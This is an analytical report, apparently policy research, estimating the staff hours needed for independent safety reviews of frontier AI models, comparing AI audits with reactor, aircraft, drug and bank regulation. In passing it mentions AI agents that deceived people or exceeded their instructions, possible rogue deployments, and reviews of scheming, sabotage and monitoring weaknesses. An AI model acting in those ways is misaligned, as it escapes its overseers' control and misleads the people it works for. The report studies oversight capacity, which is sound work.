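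Anthropic planned to correct the report in response, so METR wrote two versions of its review, one for the existing text and one for the expected correction. A few weeks earlier, METR had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and another review covers the version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. Reviewing a revised report still takes time, though presumably much less than the first review, since the same people already know the material.

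Anthropic could veto publication of the review of the automated R&D section, though it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. It didn't use the veto or redact anything. METR wants later agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### Assessing four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

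The assessment window was four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, but METR published in May, about 13 weeks after the start. It has not said how many people took part. METR lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and a study of incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Five people working half time seems a reasonable minimum for this work, and twelve working full time, about a third of METR's staff, a reasonable maximum.

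> low: 5 people × 13 weeks × 35 hours × 0.5 ≈ 1,100 hours
>
> high: 12 people × 13 weeks × 35 hours ≈ 5,500 hours

The reviews took between about 300 and 1,400 hours per company. Because the companies shared the same methods and public report, each one probably took fewer hours to assess than it would have alone.

The assessment covered only rogue deployments, not other dangers such as criminals using a released model to plan an attack. The terms also weakened the pilot as a check on the companies. Before approving the use of its information, any company could withdraw without the public finding out. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main conclusion. But it kept control of the public report, which no company had the right to approve.

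METR has moved much of its effort to this kind of work. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine METR evaluations of individual models or pairs of models published in 2025 and two in 2026. It also lists a second multi-month risk assessment, which ran from August to October 2026. An estimate of METR's workload based only on its model evaluations would miss most of its work in 2026.

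### Teams that stay for months

The six METR employees who moved into Anthropic in October 2026 have company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

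The report gives no end date. If all six reviewers work full-time, they work a combined 900 hours a month, so one full review of 5,000 to 12,000 hours would take them between six and thirteen months.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its evaluators. METR is in the top tier, and most of the others will get less access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, see less, investigate narrow questions, and need permission to publish.

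OpenAI's four pilots, announced in November, have narrower terms. Apollo Research's is the largest of those with a stated size, at 24 person-months, or 3,600 hours.

Apollo will examine four claims from OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes. Paraphrased, the claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

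UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the researchers' access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs on its models' behaviour after training. Assuming two to four people work on it, that is 420 to 840 hours. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. During the first assessment, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

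METR's pilot at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run. The run is the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the pilot is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring will go ahead only if the two agree on its scope.

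Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, some of Goodfire's hours are product development rather than external review. The available accounts of the METR and Goodfire pilots don't include team sizes or durations, so any estimate of their hours would be a guess.

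Six people seem very few to audit a laboratory that trains, tests and uses several models at once. The published criticism is mostly about what they may examine. In an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes are very narrow and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi points out that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

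OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step. These are fair defences of running a pilot, and 3,600 hours is a lot of time for four claims. But the critics are right that the pilots leave most of the company unexamined. Extra staff would not change that, because twelve people on Apollo's terms would spend 7,200 hours on the same four claims.

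### Days before a release

The tests that developers cite when they launch a model are usually much shorter. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected dates from system cards (the documents developers publish with a new model) and evaluators' reports. These sources don't state team sizes, so the last column of the table assumes three to six people working full-time.

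| Model | Reviewer | Time | Hours, if 3–6 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week | 105–210 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks from first access to release | 420–840 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before launch | 105–210 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 210–420 |
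| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days | 120–240 |

Only part of this time was available for testing. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had ten days between first access and preliminary findings. SecureBio had to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in its eight days. If results arrive in the last few days, the developer can still delay the launch or add a warning, but it has little time to fix a problem and test again.

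Reviewers' access to models has improved more visibly than the time they get. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Apollo Research checked the same model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Neither METR's summary nor Apollo's *Scheming research*, which lists its pre-release tests, gives the number of people or days involved.

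Government testers disclose even less about their time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on hacking, chemical and biological risks. In July 2025, a CAISI team also looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI does not say how large the team was or how long the work took. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but further analysis showed that they could. If the team had run out of time before that analysis, it would probably have reported both flaws as harmless.

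Changes made late in a review also add work. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so we cannot tell from its tests how well the released version resists misuse. Somebody would have to test that configuration separately. Assuming that takes two people a week, it would add only 70 hours, but reviewers would have to do the work just before launch, when they have the least time.

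### Why the recorded hours are lower than the estimate

The table lists the reviews that took place inside a developer or relied on its internal material. An asterisk marks an assumption or a figure that depends on one. Totals without an asterisk assume full-time work.

| Review | Team | Length | Scope | Main access | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, published March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Internal systems | 105 |
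| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, published October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | Monitoring system | Internal monitoring system | 210 |
| Hugging Face incident | 3 | 6 days on site; up to 4 weeks in all* | Seven questions about agents' behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers | 126–420* |
| METR on one section of Anthropic's February risk report | 2–4, part-time* | 7.4 weeks | Risks from automated research | Non-public supplement; questions to staff | 130–520* |
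| METR on four developers | 5–12* | 13 weeks | Rogue deployments | Internal models; company information | 1,100–5,500* |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | No stated end | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of an employee | 900 a month |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models, data and staff | 3,600 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 2–4* | 6 weeks | Quality of behavioural tests | Selected models, tests and results | 420–840* |
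| METR at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Model versions and records from the run | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Model internals during training | Model internals | – |

Most of the completed reviews took 100 to 600 hours, compared with 5,000 to 12,000 in the estimate. Adding up the hours of all the organisations that review the same model closes some of the gap. If each of the five outside testers that OpenAI named for o3 had spent 100 to 800 hours, roughly the range in the table of pre-release tests, the total would have been 500 to 4,000 hours, still below the estimate.

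Scope explains much of the rest. The leaner version of the estimate allowed 900 to 1,800 hours of testing for each of four threats. Apollo's pilot works out at 900 hours per claim, but all four claims concern the same threat, deception. Seen that way, Apollo is spending 3,600 hours on one threat, twice the upper figure. Four threats at that rate, plus the other tasks in the worksheet, would take:

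> 4 × 3,600 + 4,900 = 19,300 hours

This probably overstates the need, because a first pilot includes time to learn OpenAI's systems and because Apollo is examining training and internal use across several models. Still, it gives no reason to think 5,000 to 12,000 hours is too many.

The Hugging Face investigation is better evidence of how long a good review takes than the pre-release tests, because the launch date determined how long those tests lasted. When the investigators reported gaps, OpenAI extended the investigation, and their time on site tripled. They still had to leave out the questions about safeguards and repairs that a full review would have to answer.

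These totals omit work that reviewers rely on. METR used tasks it had already spent thousands of hours building and timing. For its review of Anthropic's risk report, it started from the company's own evidence. In the Hugging Face case, AI agents did most of the reading. A reviewer who lacked ready-made tests or did not trust the developer's evidence would need more hours to reach the same conclusions.

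One person found several serious weaknesses at Anthropic in 105 hours, but this doesn't show that the estimate is too high, because finding a fault takes less work than showing that there are none. A single successful attack proves that a monitoring system can fail. To show that it rarely fails, testers have to try many different attacks and find that almost all of them are caught. The testers also have to be skilled, because otherwise their failed attacks are weak evidence that the system works.

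A reasonable estimate for a narrow review is 100 to 500 hours if the tests already exist and the developer cooperates. The estimate of 5,000 to 12,000 hours for a full review is still untested, because none of these engagements was a full review.

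## Hours spent reviewing aircraft, reactors, medicines and banks

Regulators in older industries have reviewed dangerous products from end to end for decades, so their records are an independent check on the estimate that a full AI review takes 5,000 to 12,000 hours. Official figures on review hours exist for reactors and aircraft.

### A reactor design

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills companies by the hour for reviewing their applications, so it keeps count. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the staff hours for completed reviews:

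| What the NRC reviewed | Lowest (hours) | Average (hours) | Highest (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A complete reactor design (6 cases) | 108,000 | 179,395 | 257,104 |
| A licence to build and run reactors at one site (8 cases) | 44,269 | 89,261 | 178,160 |
| A site, before any decision to build (6 cases) | 14,626 | 29,104 | 64,940 |
| An amendment to a licence | 30 | 263 | 1,819 |

The average design review took as many hours as 100 people work in a year of full-time employment. That is 15 times the upper end of the AI estimate and 36 times the lower end. The hours cover engineering review, project management and writing the safety and environmental reports. They exclude discussions before the company applies, which can last years, and any work by outside contractors. The NRC charged $317 an hour in 2024, between the $200 and $400 rates used earlier to convert AI audit costs into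 hours.

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, within its 42-month schedule. According to Modern Power Systems, the first phase of the review took 115,000 hours, more than the shortest complete review in the table. NuScale submitted an application of more than 12,000 pages and made another two million pages available for inspection. The company said it had spent over two million labour hours preparing the application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. Even if the NRC's review took as many hours as the longest in the table, NuScale spent about eight hours for each hour the regulator did.

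The regulator spent some of its hours redoing work. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) explains that NuScale applied before it had finished testing some new safety features. Tests of an emergency cooling valve then led to numerous design changes during the review, and staff spent many extra hours on the new information. AI reviewers have the same problem when a developer changes a model's safeguards shortly before launch.

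The design was also the first not to depend on a safety-grade electricity supply, so reviewers could not judge the chapter on electric power in the usual way until they had finished several other chapters.

The NRC also blames its own management of the reviews. It had not routinely set or managed budgets of hours for earlier reviews, and it divided the NuScale work among so many branches that reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. The totals therefore show how many hours the reviews took, which may be more than they needed. Many AI reviews have the opposite problem of being cut short to meet a launch date.

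Later versions of a design can take much less time to review. The NRC approved NuScale's next reactor, which was partly based on the first, in May 2025, 22 months after accepting the application (NRC, 2025). Licence amendments take far less time still, an average of 263 hours.

Reviewing a reactor amendment takes about 0.15% of the hours of a design review, but that proportion, which would give 7 to 18 hours for an AI model, should not be used for AI. Reviewers of a reactor can usually tell which systems a change affects and leave the rest alone, but further training can change an AI model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to touch, so reviewers have to test for unintended changes.

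### An aircraft

Safety engineers and test pilots at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spent 110,000 hours certifying the Boeing 737 MAX over the five years to March 2017. Carl Burleson, then the agency's acting deputy head, gave this figure at a July 2019 hearing, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2021). The hours equal the work of about 12 full-time people over that period.

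The 737 MAX is a variant of the original 737, which the FAA approved in 1967, and the agency certified it by amending the existing certificate. Even so, the FAA spent about as long reviewing the MAX as the NRC did on its shortest review of a complete reactor design.

The 110,000 hours leave out most of the testing. Elwell (2019), then acting head of the FAA, told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* that the manufacturer has to run the tests and show that the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA decides whether it has done so, and can delegate part of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf and under its supervision. In 2019, 79 organisations had this authority, including Boeing, whose unit of these employees managed the MAX project.

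Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see* (2026) says its engineers are completing tens of thousands of hours of analysis of the onboard systems of the 737-10, the largest MAX model, in addition to flight tests. The FAA took part in 133 of the 297 flight tests of the original MAX, according to Elwell's testimony in Aviation Today (2019). Burleson said that FAA staff "flew or supported" all 297, which presumably includes tests they helped with but did not join.

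Two Boeing MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2019, Boeing sent the FAA a plan to change MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software. The FAA had been directly involved in the safety review of that software. At a Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins cited a *New York Times* article describing FAA managers who seemed to care more about Boeing's production schedule than about their own engineers' safety recommendations. If that is right, more hours from the same engineers might not have helped.

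### Medicines and banks

The evidence for medicines and banks is much weaker for estimating review hours, because it consists of staff numbers and deadlines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on an ordinary application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. That deadline is of little use without the size of the team, because two full-time reviewers would supply 3,000 hours in ten months and twenty would supply 30,000.

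Examiners at a large bank mostly review the firm as a whole, and they return year after year whether or not it has launched a new product. Their hours would be a better guide to embedded assessments, such as METR's at Anthropic, than to the review of one model.

The American regulators of medicines and banks employ far more people to monitor companies than they do lawyers. Stein and colleagues reproduce a count of both groups at each American regulator by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo. Monitors made up 98% of the two groups combined at the FDA and 93% at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. They made up 3% at the Federal Trade Commission, which mostly acts through legal cases. An AI regulator modelled on the FDA would need a large technical staff of its own, while one modelled on the Federal Trade Commission would rely on other people to find problems.

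### Staff per billion dollars of revenue

Stein and colleagues also used staff numbers to estimate how many people a public AI auditor might need. For each industry, they identified the parts of the regulator that collect or judge evidence about companies, estimated how many people do this work, and divided by the industry's annual revenue. They then multiplied the result by the revenue of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion for 2024. For aviation:

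> 1,822 staff ÷ $63 billion ≈ 29 staff per $1 billion
>
> 29 × 25 ≈ 720 staff for AI

The same method gives about 160 staff when based on medical devices and about 1,700 when based on cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Stein and colleagues concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing, not counting the staff who would develop the audit methods.

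The ratios are less reliable than they appear. The aviation figure assumes that FAA departments divide their staff evenly among their listed duties. Three-quarters of the 1,822 people come from Flight Standards, the part of the FAA that mainly oversees airlines, pilots and repair shops. The other 452 work on aircraft certification, which is more like reviewing an AI model. Counting only those 452 lowers the ratio from 29 to about 7.

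The paper gives a nuclear figure of 67 staff per billion dollars, but its own inputs, 36 staff and $0.36 billion, give 100. Only 12 of the 36 work on the cybersecurity programme, while the others work on fitness-for-duty checks and mock armed attacks. Counting only those 12 gives 33 per billion. The $0.36 billion is an estimate of spending on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, a tiny part of the industry's revenue. A figure scaled up from so few people and so small a market depends heavily on which staff and spending are counted.

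AI revenue has grown a lot since 2024, but there is no reliable total for 2026 yet. The figures in the news are mostly unaudited *run rates*, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When a company is growing, its run rate overstates the year's revenue. If sales grow at a steady rate and double between January and December, the run rate at the end is about 39% higher than the year's revenue. Developers' figures also usually include sales outside the US, unlike the $25 billion. The last column below therefore uses an assumed round figure of $100 billion.

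| Basis for the ratio | Staff per $1 billion | AI staff at $25 billion | AI staff at $100 billion (assumed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | 6.5 | 160 | 650 |
| Aviation, aircraft certification only | 7.2 | 180 | 720 |
| Aviation, as published | 29 | 720 | 2,900 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity, 12 staff | 33 | 830 | 3,300 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity, as published | 67 | 1,700 | 6,700 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity, corrected division | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

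At $100 billion, "hundreds" of staff becomes anywhere from 650 to 10,000. I put little weight on the higher figures because of how they are derived.

### What carries over to AI

Revenue is a poor guide to the number of reviews needed. If a developer doubles its sales of an existing model, reviewers have no second model to examine, although they may have more incidents to investigate. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the AI industry's size does not necessarily track the demand for audits. Suppose developers release ten models a year and the public auditor's staff spend all their time reviewing them. With the published aviation ratio, each model would get 130,000 hours if the industry earned $25 billion and 520,000 hours if it earned $100 billion, even if the models were identical.

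The FAA's figures show the same problem. Its 1,822 staff would work about 3.3 million hours a year, while the MAX took an average of 22,000 hours a year, less than 1% of that. Most of the agency's work is on aircraft, companies and people it has already approved, so dividing a regulator's staff hours by the number of new products would give far too many hours for each one.

The staff ratios also count only public employees. In accounting, Stein and colleagues found two relevant staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission for an industry with revenue of $145 billion, a ratio of almost zero, because private firms do nearly all the auditing. A low ratio for AI could therefore mean either that private reviewers were doing the work or that nobody was.

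The reactor and aircraft totals are more useful for estimating hours per model, because each counts the work on one product. But those products last much longer. Assume that a reactor design stays in use for 40 years and an AI model for six months before its successor replaces it:

> reactor design: 179,395 hours ÷ 40 years ≈ 4,500 hours per year of use
>
> AI model: 5,000 to 12,000 hours ÷ 0.5 years = 10,000 to 24,000 hours per year of use

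By this measure, the AI review is already more labor-intensive. That doesn't mean it is too thorough, since a model that can help build a weapon could do damage within weeks. But the comparison makes a reactor-scale review of a model hard to imagine. Ten such reviews a year would occupy about 1,000 people full-time, and finishing one within a month would take nearly 1,200.

It is less clear whether established standards make reviews shorter. Nuclear reviewers start with detailed rules about what a design must demonstrate, whereas building new tests could add 2,000 to 4,000 hours to each AI review. But every rule also gives reviewers something else to check. NuScale complained to the NRC that the burden had steadily grown from one applicant to the next, without anyone asking whether each new demand made reactors safer. AI reviews may eventually need fewer hours for inventing tests and more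 for checking requirements.

Who runs the tests matters more. The FAA mostly judges tests that Boeing has run, whereas the task-by-task estimate for AI, about 8,500 to 12,000 hours in total, includes 3,600 to 7,200 hours for reviewers to run their own. The other tasks, which take about 4,900 hours, are closer to what the FAA does, and the FAA spent about 22 times as long on the MAX. AI reviewers could save thousands of hours by relying on developers' tests in the same way, but they would first need good reasons to trust those tests. The FAA has enforceable standards and decades of experience with Boeing, and it still approved an unsafe design for the MAX.

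The AI estimate of 5,000 to 12,000 hours is therefore small compared with review hours in industries where one failure can kill hundreds of people. This suggests that the estimate is not excessive, but I don't think it justifies raising it to 100,000 hours, because the official totals also reflect legal requirements, repeated work and schedules of several years. The staff ratios don't help determine whether the estimate is reasonable, and are at most a rough guide to how large a public AI regulator might become.

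## What needs its own review, and how many such things appear in a year

Before counting reviews, we must decide what one review covers. For a reactor design or an aircraft type, a certificate records what the regulator approved. An AI model has a product name, but its developer can change the model behind that name or offer one model under two names.

### When an earlier review still holds

The conclusion of a review depends on four kinds of facts: what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what its safeguards block, and the setting in which people use it, including its tools and permissions. If a change leaves these facts the same, the old conclusion still holds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write these conditions into their findings, and want a finding to lapse automatically when one of its conditions fails.

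The table applies this test to six things a developer might submit for review. The entries are judgements and do not come from any law.

| | Abilities | Behaviour | Safeguards | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly trained model | New review | New review | New review | New review |
| Variant with further training | Short check; new review if scores rise | New review | Short check | Old review holds if tools and users are the same |
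| Same model, different safeguards | Old review holds if reviewers tested without safeguards | Short check | New review | New review if different people get access |
| Training checkpoint | Provisional result | Provisional result | Often not final yet | Nothing to review until someone uses it |
| Internal deployment | Old review holds if the model is the same | New review if it works with staff permissions | New review | New review |
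| Customer's fine-tune | Short check | Short check | New review | Depends on the customer |

A model trained from scratch starts with *pre-training*, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Reviewers can reuse their tests and their knowledge of the company, but they have to establish again what the new model can do.

It is harder to decide whether a variant needs its own review if it was made by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can have unintended effects, so reviewers can run a short set of tests in every risk area and look closely only where the results have changed. This works only if the tests are still hard enough to show an improvement.

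Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same Anthropic model with two levels of safeguards. Reviewing both in full would repeat the ability testing, which takes the most hours. Reviewers can test abilities just once if they use the version with fewer safeguards, because the stricter version may refuse questions the model could answer. Each set of safeguards still needs its own review, as do the rules on who may use the less restricted version. The count below treats such a pair as one model and one variant.

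Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, throughout training. Reviewers often have to work on one because the final version doesn't exist yet. SecureBio, for instance, spent its eight days with GPT-5.5 on two pre-release versions. Findings from a checkpoint apply to the released model only if the developer can say what changed afterwards and a short re-test confirms that they still hold. A checkpoint needs its own review only when people start using it for real work, which makes it an internal deployment.

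A count of public releases would miss GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI used the model internally and shelved its public release. A model used inside a company may have fewer safeguards than a public version would, and it may work as an agent that can edit the company's code or start experiments. Reviewers learn little about what a model could do with those permissions by testing it for public release.

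Customers' fine-tunes could easily outnumber everything else, especially if a developer publishes a model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. Nobody could review them one by one. It makes more sense for reviewers of the original model to try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, since a customer could do the same. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of measures for complying with the EU's AI Act, already calls for developers to consider fine-tuning attacks when they test their safeguards.

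### One model under EU law, several assessments

The EU has detailed rules on when a new version counts as a separate model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the developer does to it later, before or after release, is part of the same model. A developer could release six increasingly capable versions from one pre-training run and still have only one model for legal purposes.

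The European Commission's draft guidelines were stricter than the final ones. Under the draft, a developer that changed its own model using more than a third of the original *training compute* (the total number of calculations used in training) would have created a new model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the final threshold applies only to other companies that modify the model.

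One model can still need several assessments. Developers that follow the Code carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and repeat it if they have reason to think something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, serious incidents, and advances in testing that cast doubt on the earlier results. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

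A developer also has to update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models. The developer can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will be released within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

Each full assessment needs qualified outside evaluators, but developers can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still valid. They also don't need outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to a reference model. Such a model must not create any materially different risk scenario or have any known difference that would materially raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on suitable tests, apart from small increases that don't affect the risk. A smaller, cheaper version will often qualify, but a new flagship rarely will, since its higher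 scores are usually the reason for releasing it.

The reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped. If four smaller versions relied on the same reference model, one such finding could require four new assessments.

A developer can also proceed without outside evaluators if it looked for them early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A shortage of reviewers would therefore lower the number of outside evaluations the Code requires, and a developer could comply with the Code without anyone outside the company having tested the model.

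The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This might cover a model that maintains the software behind a commercial chatbot, but might not cover one that only helps researchers plan the next training run. Whether it covers GPT-6.1 Astra depends on what OpenAI's staff used the model for.

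Almost no customers who modify a model should reach the EU threshold, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 3.3 × 10^25, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives for GPT-4o, the largest 2024 model in its data. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A customer who does exceed the threshold is responsible only for the modification.

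Many customers won't know the original figure because developers often keep it secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that these customers can instead use a third of 10^25 operations for models in the most capable class. For the model in the example, that lowers the threshold tenfold. The threshold is still a poor guide to danger, since someone can strip out a model's refusals with far less training.

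### American laws

State laws in the US create much less demand for outside reviewers. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also send state officials their risk assessments and reports of serious incidents (DLA Piper, 2026), but they can do all of this without outside reviewers.

Illinois requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The report must say how much outside evaluators were involved, if at all. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

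Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require outside audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. But each annual audit covers the company's compliance and internal controls, not a particular model, so a developer needs one audit a year whether it releases one model or twelve.

But the work requires people with scarce expertise. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety among the Illinois law's requirements for auditors, along with independence and freedom from financial conflicts. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law effectively covers every major frontier developer in the world, because people in Illinois can use their models.

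The voluntary White House accord doesn't determine how many models outsiders will examine, so the count below adds nothing for it.

Suppose a developer releases a new flagship in January, a more capable upgrade of it in May and a small, cheap version in June, and changes nothing else that year. Under the Code, the first two releases need outside evaluators, if the developer can find any, and the small version probably does not. The six-month update would fall due in November, but the developer can skip it because the model has not changed. Under the Illinois rules that apply from 2028, the developer would publish two transparency reports, or three if the small version counts as a new frontier model, and have one audit, which would cover different questions from the Code's outside evaluations.

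### Reviewing models or reviewing companies

METR has already done both kinds of review. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in early 2026 it assessed four developers at the company level.

Reviewing companies at fixed intervals makes demand predictable. If eight developers each have two reviews a year, there are 16 reviews, whether the companies release 20 models in total or 80. Each review will probably take longer at a company with more models, but reviewers need to examine its security, monitoring and decision-making only once per review.

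The disadvantage is timing. Suppose a company has one audit a year and each of its models stays in use for six months. A model has a 50% chance of being in use on the day of the audit. Auditors can examine the records of a retired model, but their findings come too late to affect its release. With two audits a year, every model would be in use for one of them, but on average the audit would come three months after launch, when half of the model's time in use was already over.

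To their scheduled reviews of slow-moving matters, Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. Demand then still rises with the number of releases, but more slowly:

> reviews per year = companies × scheduled reviews + events that need their own review

With eight companies, two scheduled reviews each and 20 events, the total is 36 reviews. If events double to 40, the total rises by 56%, to 56, rather than doubling. Combining scheduled and event reviews seems a better use of scarce reviewers than starting from scratch at every launch, as long as the event reviews happen before the release.

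### A forecast from computing power

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of large models from the computing power available to train them. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of another researcher's forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical trend in training (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast. In their forecast, 40% of this computing power goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026. They divided that share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute.

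The table gives median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to the most capable class.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models above 10^25 operations by the end of the year | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 operations by the end of the year | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
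| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest so far | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Subtracting the medians gives about 32 models that pass 10^25 operations during 2026 and about 17 that pass 10^26. The 10^25 threshold is becoming a poor definition of the frontier. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting of that part of the Code. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to its rules for the most capable models, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years.

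The number of models close to the largest is much steadier, because the comparison moves up as models grow. It depends mainly on how concentrated the industry is. In the middle of Kumar and Manning's assumed range, the largest training run uses about 16% of the year's training compute. Suppose that models within a factor of ten of it use 90% of the total, and that their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their average size is then about 39% of the largest, which gives:

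> 0.90 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14 models

The even spread is this report's assumption, but the result is close to the forecast of 15. The same calculation would give 46 models if the largest run used only 5% of the training compute, and about five if it used 50%. The total amount of computing power doesn't affect the result because it cancels out.

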